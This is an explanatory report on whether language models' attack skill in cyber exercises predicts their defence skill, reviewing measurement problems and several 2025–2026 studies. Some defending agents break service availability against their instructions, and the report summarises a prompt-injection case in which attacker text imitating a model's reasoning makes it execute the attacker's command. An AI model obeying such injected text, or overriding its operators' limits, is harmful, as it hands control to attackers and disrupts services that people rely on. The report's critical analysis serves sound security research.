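# Does a language model's skill as an attacker predict its skill as a defender? The evidence, and what it means for testing control-room models

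## The two roles, and what it means for one to predict the other

In a security exercise, a red team attacks a computer system with its owner's permission, and a blue team defends it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now play either role, and researchers have begun to score them in both. Anyone who would put such a model in the control room of a power plant or a waterworks has a practical reason to ask whether a model that attacks well will also defend well, and whether one that attacks poorly will also defend poorly.

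The answer turns on what "attack", "defend" and "predict" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### Red, blue, and a second kind of blue

Red teaming began in the military, where planners simulated an enemy's tactics to find the weak points of their own plans (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025, *Organization Matters*). Computer security later adopted the practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the official American definitions. It defines a *red team* as a group that emulates an adversary in order to improve the defence, by demonstrating what a successful attack does and which countermeasures work. A *blue team* must defend against mock attackers over a significant period, in a realistic operational setting, under rules that a neutral referee enforces. (NIST also uses the term for a group that inspects a customer's network and recommends repairs.) A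 paper may report "blue-team performance" from a test that meets little of the first definition, such as one in which a model reads log files for an hour.

*From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) describes what language models do in each role using two frameworks that security staff already use. For the red, or attacking, role it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials, moving from one machine to the next and smuggling data out. Models help attackers by planning attacks, writing phishing emails and exploit code, running scanning tools, and exploiting known flaws when someone supplies instructions. For the blue, or defending, role it uses NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Models help defenders by digesting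 threat reports, drafting incident notices, maintaining configuration policies and writing backup scripts. Abuadbba and colleagues found much less research on how well models defend than on how well they attack.

Their list of blue tasks is mostly paperwork and is now dated. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put models inside simulated company networks and had them harden machines, watch for intruders and respond during an attack. This is active defence, which protects a system either by fixing weaknesses beforehand or by catching an intruder who has exploited one.

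Defence has another meaning when the defender is a language model, because an attacker can target the model instead of the network. A model reads emails, web pages and tool outputs as part of its job, and any of these may contain text written to misdirect it. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, gives an example in which the attacker writes a passage that imitates the defending model's step-by-step reasoning. The defender then treats the passage as its own reasoning and copies out the attacker's command. Resistance to manipulation is a model's ability to withstand such attacks and continue its proper task.

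It seems quite possible for a model to have one kind of defensive ability without the other. Spotting a stolen password in ten thousand log entries takes knowledge of networks and a lot of patience, while ignoring a fake instruction takes knowing whose instructions count. A model could patch every server in a building and still follow a fake instruction in an email to open the door.

Yet both kinds of work are called "blue team", so a result about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about the other. *ACEA* (2026), a platform for matches between attacking and defending models, uses the term even more loosely. Its blue team is a filter that blocks suspicious messages before they reach a target model. One version is a three-stage classifier, and a minimal version asks a model a single yes-or-no question about each message. Testing such a filter is legitimate and belongs with tests of resistance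 to manipulation, although the filter protects another model rather than itself. The results are almost no evidence of which models would find an intruder in a water company's network.

In this report, "red-team capability" means how well a model attacks, whether the target is a computer or another model. "Blue-team capability" covers both active defence and resistance to manipulation, and we note which of the two each study measured.

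### Where the scores come from

Many attack scores come from capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. The organisers hide secret strings, called flags, on target machines, and a player who breaks in can read them out as proof. The attacker's score is the share of flags captured. If there is also a defender, the defender's score is the share of flags the attacker fails to capture.

The other common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts or sessions in which the attacker reaches its goal. A high ASR is good for an attacker and bad for a defender. If good attackers are also good defenders, models' ASRs as attackers will therefore be negatively correlated with their ASRs as defenders, which could be misread as the skills being opposed. Subtracting the defender's ASR from 100 makes a higher score better in both roles.

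A more serious problem is that an ASR depends on everything in the encounter, including how many tries the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison of two jailbreaks (methods for getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse). One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had drawn 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the second had drawn only one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Most of the difference in scores could therefore come from the extra tries.

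A judge, usually another model, decides whether each attack succeeded, and its mistakes also affect the measured ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems are equally safe, with half of all attacks succeeding against each, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, but recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% against the second. The judge's errors then lower the first system's measured ASR and raise the second's.

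Results also depend on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a bare model into an agent. In *GPT-Red*, the model GPT-5.5 attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, and did about as well as human red-teamers. Its success rate rose substantially when it was given one extra tool, which let it access the defending model while preparing its attacks, even though GPT-5.5 itself had not changed. If researchers build a rich harness for the attacking role and a thin one for the defending role, the difference they measure between attack and defence may be a difference between the harnesses. Sometimes even the model's identity is uncertain. The *ACEA* platform did not record which model served each target, so the researchers had to work it out afterwards by matching timestamps in a request log.

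### Three questions that look like one

Even with decent attack and defence scores for several models, the question "Does attack skill predict defence skill?" could mean any of the following.

The question could be whether the models that rank highest in attack also rank highest in defence. A buyer wants to know this when the only published scores are attack scores.

The question could be whether a single model tends to succeed at both jobs on the same tasks. A model might try to exploit and repair each of ten software flaws, and manage to exploit five and repair five. It may repair the same five flaws it exploited, in which case success at one job goes with success at the other, or it may repair only the five it could not exploit. The totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the results for each flaw. The answer can differ from the answer about ranking. If a weak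 model exploits two flaws and repairs two others, and a strong model exploits five and repairs the other five, the better attacker is also the better defender, although neither model did both jobs on the same flaw.

The question could also be whether the average defence score is lower than the average attack score. This difference, which we can call a level gap, is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to misread, because it is compatible with any relationship between the two sets of scores, including one where attack scores predict defence scores perfectly.

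Two invented examples show this. Each of four models, A to D, has the same attack score in both examples. The four defence scores are also the same, but which model has which score differs.

| Model | Attack score | Defence score, example 1 | Defence score, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 15 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 10 |

In both examples the average attack score is 50 and the average defence score is 12.5, a level gap of 37.5 points. In example 1 the models rank in the same order in both roles, so anyone who knew the attack scores could have named the best defender.

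To put a number on example 2 one can use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It replaces scores with ranks and runs from +1, when the two orders agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Counting from the lowest score up, the attack ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the defence ranks in example 2 are 3, 1, 4, 2. The differences are −2, 1, −1 and 2. Their squares are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. So ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The attack scores now carry no information about the order of the defenders. In example 1 every d is zero and ρ is 1.

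Example 2 shows decorrelation, the absence of a reliable link between the two sets of scores. A paper that reports that its models scored 50 in attack and only 12.5 in defence has not shown decorrelation, because its defence test may just have been harder. A harder test can change the gap between attack and defence scores, but it doesn't change their correlation if it only shifts or stretches the scores. Yang and Rouder (2026) point out in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* that changing the zero point or the size of the unit leaves a correlation the same, just as it makes no difference whether temperature is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

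### Why a handful of models misleads

Real data would be messier than Example 2, and four models would be far too few to establish a correlation of any size, including zero.

If attack and defence skill were unrelated, a third of studies with three models would still find a perfect correlation, positive or negative, by chance. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, one of which matches the attack ranking and one of which reverses it. The other four give ρ = 0.5 or ρ = −0.5, so three models without ties cannot produce a correlation of zero. Perfect results quickly become less likely by chance as models are added (a chance reversal happens once in 24 with four models and once in 120 with five), but weaker correlations remain uncertain for longer. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, which includes both a weak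 reverse relationship and a strong positive one.

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017), a psychology paper on human test-takers, cites simulations suggesting that a stable correlation requires close to 250 people, or 28 if the true correlation is as high as 0.7 and one accepts more error. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared only five models as attackers.

More models would not cure the next problem, which is noise. Run the same agent twice on the same network and it may take a different path and get a different score. Hedge and colleagues use "reliability" for the extent to which a test ranks the same individuals the same way each time. It is a number from 0 to 1: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between those tested. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation takes its name, worked out what unreliable tests do to a correlation:

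observed r = true r × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Here r is the ordinary correlation between scores. The formula holds only roughly for ranks, but the effect is similar. If the true correlation between attack and defence skill is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the researcher can expect to observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, so a strong link will look weak. With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.6, which psychologists often class as good, Hedge and colleagues get 0.42.

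When researchers average each individual's trials and correlate the averages, as they usually do, Yang and Rouder note that only more trials per individual will reduce this shrinkage. Extra individuals just add more blurred points to the plot. For language models, that means running each model many times in each role, which is expensive when one run is an hours-long intrusion. It also means that a low correlation from a study with one or two runs per model is weak evidence of decorrelation. (A high one from such a study deserves suspicion as well. Noise shrinks correlations on average, but in a small sample it sometimes inflates them, and inflated results are more likely to reach print.)

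The remaining problem is that researchers like to test the strongest models, which are similar in skill. Suppose the noise in a test's scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across a broad mix of models whose true skill has a standard deviation of 20 points, the test's reliability is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. Among top models whose true skill has a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same test has a reliability of 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, because there is less difference to detect. If both tests have these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.64 in the broad mix and 0.4 among the top models. Narrowing the range of skill usually lowers the true correlation too, which would reduce the observed correlation further.

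An easy test causes the same problem by bunching scores near the top of the scale. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a standard set of CTF challenges, and describe scores above 80% as common among leading models.

Personnel selection has a long record of judging entrance tests by how well they rank the people already admitted, a mistake that *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* credits the psychologist Cyril Burt with naming the "time-honoured fallacy". *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* examined whether an entrance test predicted conscripts' marks in a cyber-soldier course, but it could only include the 27 who finished the training, and the army had picked them partly for their high scores on the test. The correlation among them therefore understates how well the test predicts marks across all applicants.

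The fallacy applies when the question is whether attack and defence skill are related in general. Someone asking that should test weak and strong models together, or correct for the narrow range. But someone choosing among four leading models needs to know the correlation within the top group. If it stays low after enough repeated runs to deal with the noise, attack scores are of little help in making that choice.

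## A small model that fails as an attacker and holds as a defender: the Dynamic Cyber Ranges study

In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges study, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues released in April 2026, a small model called alias2-mini attacked eight simulated company networks and captured none of their 164 flags. It then defended two of those networks against a much stronger attacker and lost no more flags than a leading model did in the same job. These results don't show that a buyer can ignore attack scores when choosing a defender, because alias2-mini's defence collapsed on a larger network and most of the tests it passed could not have separated good defenders from mediocre ones.

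Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, makes alias2-mini for customers who want to run a model on their own machines instead of sending data to a cloud service. The launch post, *Presenting alias2-mini* (March 2026), describes the model as compact but gives no parameter count, so "small" here means roughly that it fits on a workstation. The study's lead researcher works for the company, which affects how far the results can be trusted.

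### The attacker, the networks and the defenders

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people practise attack and defence. Most ranges are static, with nothing defending the machines during an attack. The researchers thought these were too easy for the strongest models, so they added a second agent to defend the machines while the first attacked them.

The attacking agent was a language model in a harness called CAI, which Alias Robotics also develops. It worked from one computer with standard hacking tools. It started with the address of an entry point and had to find everything behind it by scanning. A human gave it one message at the start and typed "continue" if it stalled.

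The researchers used three sets of networks. The first was two labs from PRO Labs, a commercial training product. The larger lab, Dante, has 15 machines and 27 flags. The models only attacked in these labs, because PRO Labs does not let customers install their own defenders. The second set was eight networks of 2 to 30 machines from MHBench, with an hour per session. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduced MHBench to test attackers on networks where they must move from machine to machine. The third set was two scenarios, of roughly 20 and 15 machines, from CYBER RANGES, a platform for military and government training. Sessions there lasted many hours, and the score was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

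A defending agent read logs and watched network traffic. It could change firewall rules and passwords, stop suspicious programs, cut off infected machines or set up decoys. The researchers tried three placements on MHBench. In "chokepoint", one agent guarded one machine on a route the attacker might take. In "per-machine", every machine had its own agent. In "hostmanager", a single agent had root access (full administrative control) to all the machines.

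### Flags taken and flags kept

On Dante, alias2-mini captured 1 of 27 flags in almost eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 captured 8 in its best run, and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14. A team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19, but the researchers excluded five because the agents had found published solutions online. On MHBench, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%, and alias2-mini captured none. The researchers therefore used Opus 4.6 as the attacker in every experiment with a defender.

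Dynamic Cyber Ranges tested defence on two MHBench networks, EquifaxSmall (6 machines) and EnterpriseA (30 machines). The table shows how many flags the attacker captured, so a lower number means a better defence. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Opus 4.6 as defender and the second is for alias2-mini.

| Network and defence | Flags lost: Opus 4.6 | Flags lost: alias2-mini | Minutes to first flag | Defender's cost |
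|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall, undefended | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 29 | – |
| Chokepoint (web server) | 4 | 4 | 53 / 38 | $10.39 / $7.88 |
| Per-machine | 0 | 0 | – | $11 / $51 |
| Hostmanager | 0 | 0 | – | $2.81 / $6.41 |
| EnterpriseA, undefended | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 22 | – |
| Chokepoint (web server) | 18 | 18 | 34 / 47 | $2.10 / $11 |
| Chokepoint (database) | 20 | 20 | 26 / 51 | $2.30 / $15 |
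| Chokepoint (employee's machine) | 21 | 20 | 23 / 32 | $1.85 / $2.65 |
| Per-machine | 0 | 0 | – | $63 / $2.15 |
| Hostmanager | 0 | 0 | – | $1.31 / $2.05 |

The two defenders differ by a single flag in the whole table. Alias2-mini was also quicker, completing its first round of hardening in 3 to 5 minutes against 4 to 15 for Opus 4.6, but it cost more in six of the eight comparisons. Some of its costs are hard to explain. Six copies defending EquifaxSmall cost $51, while thirty copies defending EnterpriseA cost $2.15.

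Placement mattered far more than the choice of model. EquifaxSmall has two web servers with the same flaw in Apache Struts, common web software. When a defender secured one server, the attacker broke into the other and found stored login keys there. It used them to reach all four databases, where a default password gave it full control. Neither defender could have stopped this from the machine it was guarding. On EnterpriseA, the chokepoint defender guarded a database in a part of the network that the attacker never reached.

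The researchers report defence as the percentage of all flags kept, which makes these chokepoint results look better than they are. The database defender scores 33%, although the attacker took the same 20 flags it took with no defender.

### Quick to notice, slow to change the locks

The models' results no longer matched on the larger of the two CYBER RANGES scenarios, a technology company's network. Its user accounts belong to a Windows domain, a central directory whose administrator can control every account. A monitoring system collects logs from the machines. Without a defender, the attacker needed 4 hours 11 minutes to take control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered.

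Both defenders started half an hour before the attacker. Alias2-mini used part of that time to remove a backdoor left by an earlier, simulated intruder. Opus 4.6 failed to remove the backdoor in its own session. Alias2-mini then noticed the new attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. The researchers call this ten times faster, but their rounded times work out to six times faster.

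The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, about what it had managed with no defender. Alias2-mini had launched 66 agents in parallel, but none of them changed the domain's passwords or secured any Windows machines. Alias2-mini also left the monitoring system on its default passwords, with a log database that required no password. The attacker guessed the outer firewall's password within 15 minutes, reached that database and found a domain administrator's password in the stored logs. After 1 hour 44 minutes it had copied the password data for every account in the domain.

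In the fourth hour, alias2-mini disabled password logins on its own computer without first installing a key to replace them, and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise. The researchers list this among the critical failures, but it almost certainly did not decide the outcome, because the attacker had already controlled the domain for about two hours. alias2-mini lost the network because it left old passwords in place and the logs open.

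Opus 4.6 also made the second of those errors. It changed all the domain passwords but left the monitoring system's factory passwords unchanged, and the attacker read the new domain passwords in the logged commands that set them. Still, the attacker needed 12 hours 9 minutes to win and took over 6 machines instead of 11.

The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence for Opus 4.6 as a defender than it looks. The attacker also took only 6 of 13 machines in an earlier session with no defender, because several workstations crashed. The longer time is better evidence that the new passwords slowed the attack, but it comes from one session.

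The researchers attribute alias2-mini's failure to its instructions. They wrote and tested the defender's prompt with Opus 4.6 and gave the same text to alias2-mini, and smaller models often need more explicit directions. This is plausible, and an instruction such as "change every default password" might have led to a different result. But if an unsuitable prompt can ruin a defence, it can also ruin an attack, so alias2-mini's zero on MHBench may be as poor a measure of its ability as its defeat here.

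On the other CYBER RANGES scenario, a healthcare provider connected to a government agency, the attacker took no machines from either defender, so both defences got the same score. Opus 4.6 removed existing malware, added 17 firewall rules, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the firewalls, looked for Windows techniques in the wrong part of the network while the attacker used Linux tools, and never detected the attack. The network survived because it already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. The attacker also had less time, because the researchers ended this session after 4 hours 39 minutes, whereas taking over the undefended network had taken about 48 hours over several sessions.

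### Why equal scores need not mean equal ability

The defender starts with large advantages. On MHBench it could log in as an administrator to the machines it protected, while the attacker had to obtain each login. On CYBER RANGES it also had the network plan, the monitoring tools and the half-hour head start. An attacker has to find a weakness, exploit it, look for credentials and move on, and the attack stops if any step fails. A defender with full control can stop the attack without knowing its steps, by following a standard checklist: close ports, tighten login rules and remove excess privileges. It seems quite possible for a model to know the checklist and still be unable to improvise an intrusion.

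That would explain how a poor attacker could defend well, which is useful to know when hardening a familiar set of servers. But the explanation is about an easy task. The enterprise scenario suggests that access and knowledge are not enough once the defender has to decide which of many possible jobs matter most, and the researchers draw the same conclusion.

An easy task also bunches scores at the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark "saturated" when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest achieved. They found this in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. The four per-machine and hostmanager comparisons on MHBench fit this description, since no defender can lose fewer than zero flags. In the four chokepoint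 comparisons, the network's layout largely determined the score. So almost nothing in the table could have revealed a difference in skill.

The defenders reached the ceiling on EnterpriseA, under both the per-machine and hostmanager placements, by setting the firewalls to drop incoming traffic by default. This made every server unreachable, even though the prompt had told them to keep each machine's services running. The attacker got nothing, but customers presumably couldn't have used the servers either. Flags measure only secrecy and control, so a defender that disconnected every machine would get full marks. In a plant, where operators need to reach their controllers, such a defence could do as much damage as the intruder.

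Another weakness is that each entry in the table appears to come from a single session, which would give each defender four perfect sessions. A defender that kept the attacker out only 80% of the time would still have a 41% chance of four perfect sessions in a row (0.8⁴), so the two models could differ considerably in reliability without the difference appearing in these results. With Opus 4.6 guarding an employee's machine, the attacker captured one more flag than it had with no defender, which suggests that results vary by chance. The researchers write that the variation between runs calls for statistics, not single sessions. Their attacker was also conspicuous despite instructions to be stealthy, so they expect that the experiments overstate how well the defenders detect intruders.

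The attack scores have the opposite problem, a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that weak and middling models all score near zero. Alias2-mini is a fairly capable attacker on smaller tasks. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) gave models three attempts at each of the 33 Cybench challenges. Alias2-mini solved 16, the same number as GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 solved 24. Alias2-mini's zero on MHBench means that it could not carry out an intrusion across several machines within an hour using that harness.

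The harness may explain a good part of this. Singer and colleagues found that models did badly on MHBench networks when they had to type each command themselves, and much better when they could give broad orders, such as "infect this host", for specialised programs to carry out. Smaller models with those programs captured at least one target in 9 of 10 networks, while larger models with an ordinary command line and an expert's prompt did so in only 2.

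Even if the study's results are taken at face value, two models tested in both roles are too few to show whether attack and defence skill are correlated. On MHBench, their defence scores are nearly tied. On the enterprise network, the one test where the defender's decisions clearly affected the outcome, Opus 4.6 held out longer and lost fewer machines, so the better attacker was also the better defender. Alias2-mini was faster at detection, however, so the answer depends partly on the measure used. Alias2-mini scored 0% in attack and 100% in its best defences because the attack test was hard and the defence test was easy, not because the two skills are uncorrelated.

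Alias Robotics sells alias2-mini, so it has a financial interest in the results, but the study declares no competing interests. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a promotional post the company published in April 2026, advertises the equal flag scores and the 3-to-5-minute hardening as proof of "military-grade defense". The post also acknowledges a defensive failure on the enterprise network, but that failure was Opus 4.6's, which the post attributes to "our defensive agent". It omits alias2-mini's loss of 11 machines. The study reports that loss in detail, which counts in the researchers' favour, but its abstract gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0 to 55%. That range cannot include alias2-mini's loss on the enterprise network, or the chokepoint sessions, in which the attacker took 60 to 70% of the flags.

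Alias Robotics also does not market alias2-mini as a specialist defender. Its product page, *Cybersecurity-specialized LLMs*, says the company trained the alias models "from the ground up" for penetration testers and red teams as well as for defenders, and the scores it advertises are mostly from hacking contests. That training makes alias2-mini an odd example of defensive skill without offensive skill.

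### What a fairer comparison would need

The easiest improvement would be to add a third defender that uses no language model, just a fixed script that closes ports, changes default passwords and tightens login rules on every machine. If the script also loses no flags, the test measures the value of those steps, and we can't use the models' perfect scores to tell which model defends better.

The next step would be to test defenders against attacks that defeat the script. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system that combines fixed rules with a language model, and includes one such attack. The signs of intrusion were too noisy for any simple threshold to catch, and the rules alone lost all five flags. With a model connecting clues from different machines, the system kept all five. Against an attack like that, one model could do better than another. The scoring should also deduct points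 for every service the defender breaks, and undefended sessions should last as long as defended ones.

Researchers could test how much of the result comes from the defender's advantages by removing them one at a time: first the head start, then the network plan, then access to some of the machines. If alias2-mini fell behind Opus 4.6 without them, that would mean the easy conditions produced the tie on MHBench. Researchers could also give one model both jobs in a single contest, as some of the same researchers had done earlier. Either way, each model should have a prompt and harness prepared with equal care for each role, and people with no stake in any of the models should run the test.

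It would also need more models and more runs. Expense partly justifies keeping such studies small. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing 9 attack systems with 10 models on 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. But a smaller design is affordable. Eight models playing both roles on two networks, five times each, would need 160 sessions. At Singer and colleagues' upper limits of $15 and 75 minutes per attack, those sessions would cost $2,400 and take 200 hours, plus a few dollars per session for a hostmanager defender. With eight models, any correlation would still have a wide margin of error, but five runs of each would at least show whether two defenders that tied once would keep tying.

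## The same model on both sides of a hacking contest

Some of the Dynamic Cyber Ranges researchers had already run contests in which one model attacked and defended at the same time. These were attack-and-defence CTFs. In the more common "Jeopardy" CTFs, teams solve separate puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or exploiting a faulty web page, and nobody attacks them while they work. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack-and-defence contest as one in which each team protects its own flawed services while attacking those of its opponents.

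The organisers also check availability, meaning that every team's services still work, and deduct points when they don't. Flag counts such as those in Dynamic Cyber Ranges don't measure availability.

### Twenty-three matches of fifteen minutes

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI systems are better at attacking or defending. Using the CAI harness, they ran 23 matches on Battlegrounds, a service of the training company Hack The Box. Each match had two teams, giving 46 team results, and each team had a red agent to attack and a blue agent to defend, working in parallel. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025 that newer models have since overtaken.

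Each team received a copy of the same flawed Linux machine. The blue agent had the administrator's password to its own copy. It was prompted to repair flaws and look for intruders without changing passwords or blocking all incoming connections, so it could not shut everyone out as the defenders in Dynamic Cyber Ranges had. The red agent had only the address of the rival's copy and was prompted not to overload the server or guess passwords by brute force.

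The researchers counted an attack as successful if the red agent gained initial access, meaning it could log in or run commands on the rival's machine, even if it never found a flag. They counted a defence as successful if the blue agent repaired at least one flaw. They tested whether the two success rates differed, with equal rates as the null hypothesis.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test to judge whether the difference between attack and defence could be due to chance. The 46 attacks and 46 defences produced 38 successes in total. The test calculates how often chance would divide those 38 at least as unevenly as in the real results if the role made no difference. This probability is the p-value, and the researchers called a difference significant if p was below 0.05.

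### What counts as a defence

Red agents gained access 13 times and blue agents patched something 25 times, so defence looked clearly stronger. The researchers then applied two stricter definitions of a successful defence. "Operational defence" required a patch and full availability throughout the match. "Complete defence" also required that the enemy never gained access.

| Measure | Teams (of 46) | Rate | p-value against initial access |
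|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (attack) | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Operational defence | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Complete defence | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The same 46 results can therefore make defence look almost twice as successful as attack, or about half as successful. Anyone who cites this study as showing that models defend better, or that they attack and defend equally well, has chosen one of the table's definitions. The first definition would be a poor choice for a waterworks, where services must stay up.

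The last two rows do not show that the roles are equal either, because a high p-value means only that the analysis did not detect a difference. For attack against operational defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack, so the data are consistent with a large difference in either direction.

The match-by-match results also show that a single patch did little to keep attackers out. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defender had patched something (32%), and 5 of the 21 whose defender had patched nothing (24%). Some of those patches may have come after the break-in, and others may have fixed the wrong flaw. Patching also put services at risk. Only 11 of the 25 teams that patched kept their services fully available, compared with 14 of the 21 that patched nothing. Balassone and colleagues observed defending agents changing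 settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and losing points for it.

The contest's scoring rewarded doing nothing. A team could earn 300 points for flags and 200 for availability, and the most common result, in nine matches, was a draw at 200 each with no flags taken. In five of those nine, neither team had patched anything. Eleven matches had a winner, but availability decided ten of them. In the other, a red agent found a password in a command history left on an open file server, logged in with it, and used a Python program with excessive privileges to take full control.

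Even under the strictest definition, some successful defenses were luck, because they include matches in which the attacker never found a way in. People also redirected agents that had lost focus, so the models were not working entirely alone.

A shorter conference version, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), *Cybersecurity AI*, makes bolder claims than the 2025 version. It says the results decisively refute the idea that AI favours attackers, and it attributes them to the architecture of language models, which it describes as better at recognising patterns than at inventing new ones. The experiment could not test this explanation because it used only one model. The explanation also fits badly with the last two rows of the table, where the defence rates are lower than the attack rates. The 2025 version says that the findings may not hold outside such contests.

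### Did success in one role go with success in the other?

Whatever the definition, one model's average rates cannot show whether good attackers tend to be good defenders. Claude Sonnet 4's attack and defence scores give only one point on a graph, and a line of any slope can pass through it.

The study can still be used to check something narrower, whether the teams that broke in were also more likely to patch. Of the 46 teams, 8 did both, 5 only broke in, 17 only patched, and 16 did neither. Since 13 teams broke in and 25 patched, about 7 would be expected to do both if the two successes were unrelated (13 × 25 / 46). Scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0 gives a correlation of 0.09, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.74. If a defence must also keep the services running, only two teams succeeded in both roles, compared with about three expected by chance.

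Balassone and colleagues argue that pairing each team's attack with its own defence would have strengthened their main result. That is true only if teams that succeed in one role tend to succeed in the other. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 22 teams that succeeded in exactly one role. It gives p = 0.017, close to the unpaired test's 0.019, which again suggests little connection between success in the two roles.

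Noise in the results makes this weaker evidence of decorrelation. Both teams in a match had the same model, prompts and machine, so each match was also a repeated measurement. The two red agents got different results in 5 of the 23 matches, and the two blue agents in 7, which gives a reliability of about 0.46 for attack and 0.39 for defence. By Spearman's formula, even a perfect link between how easy a machine is to attack and how easy it is to defend would then appear as a correlation of only about 0.4. The 95% interval around the observed 0.09 runs from about −0.2 to almost 0.4, and it should be wider because two teams playing on the same machine are not independent.

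Comparing matches instead of teams gives a hint of a link between attackers' and defenders' success. At least one defender patched something in eight of the nine matches where an attacker got in, and in eight of the 14 where none did. Perhaps some machines had flaws that were easier for both sides to find. But chance would produce a difference this large about 18% of the time.

When the results are split by type of flaw, however, the model seems to defend better against the flaws it is worse at exploiting. Balassone and colleagues report that attackers never succeeded through SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form, while defenders detected it every time. Attackers did best with command injection, which makes a server run the attacker's instructions, and defenders detected that flaw only 62.5% of the time. Across the five types in the study, the rank correlation between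 attackers gaining access and defenders detecting the flaw is −0.7.

This correlation is doubtful for two reasons. With only five flaw types, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance 23% of the time. The rates also disagree with the study's own detailed records. The appendix names SQL injection as the flaw on only one machine, Police, where neither defender detected anything. It also lists SQL injection as an attack pattern on a second machine, Circus, where all four defenders over two matches detected a flaw. Across both machines, defenders detected a flaw in four of six cases, whereas the study reports detection every time. The study also counts one break-in in eight attempts on machines with unsafe file uploads, but both attackers got into Workspace, which the appendix lists as one of those machines. Recounting from the match results and the appendix's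 flaw labels changes the correlation from −0.7 to about +0.7, or to about +0.2 if Circus counts as SQL injection. None of these numbers deserves much weight, because there were so few matches and the researchers assigned the labels by reading the agents' logs.

### Claude against human teams

Contests designed for people also show a model in both roles. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers seven that the company entered Claude in between February and June 2025. Two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams protect a network against live human attackers. The other five were Jeopardy-style contests, which mostly test offensive skills but also include some cryptography and forensics.

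| Contest | Type | Claude's result | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier | Defence | 10th of 28 | College teams |
| CCDC western regional | Defence | 6th of 9 | College teams that had qualified |
| PicoCTF | Puzzles | 297th of 10,460 | High-school students |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human | Puzzles | 30th of 161 | Enthusiasts and AI teams |
| Airbnb | Puzzles | 39th of about 180 | Invited technology companies |
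| PlaidCTF | Puzzles | Solved nothing | Experts |
| DEF CON qualifier | Puzzles | Solved nothing | Leading experts |

Claude finished in the top 3% of PicoCTF and only in the top 36% of its better defensive contest. This doesn't show that Claude was much better at attack, because a placing depends as much on the other entrants as on Claude. PicoCTF is aimed at teenagers, and more than a third of its teams solved nothing. A few weeks later, Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF. Its results differed more from one puzzle contest to another than between the puzzle contests and the defensive ones.

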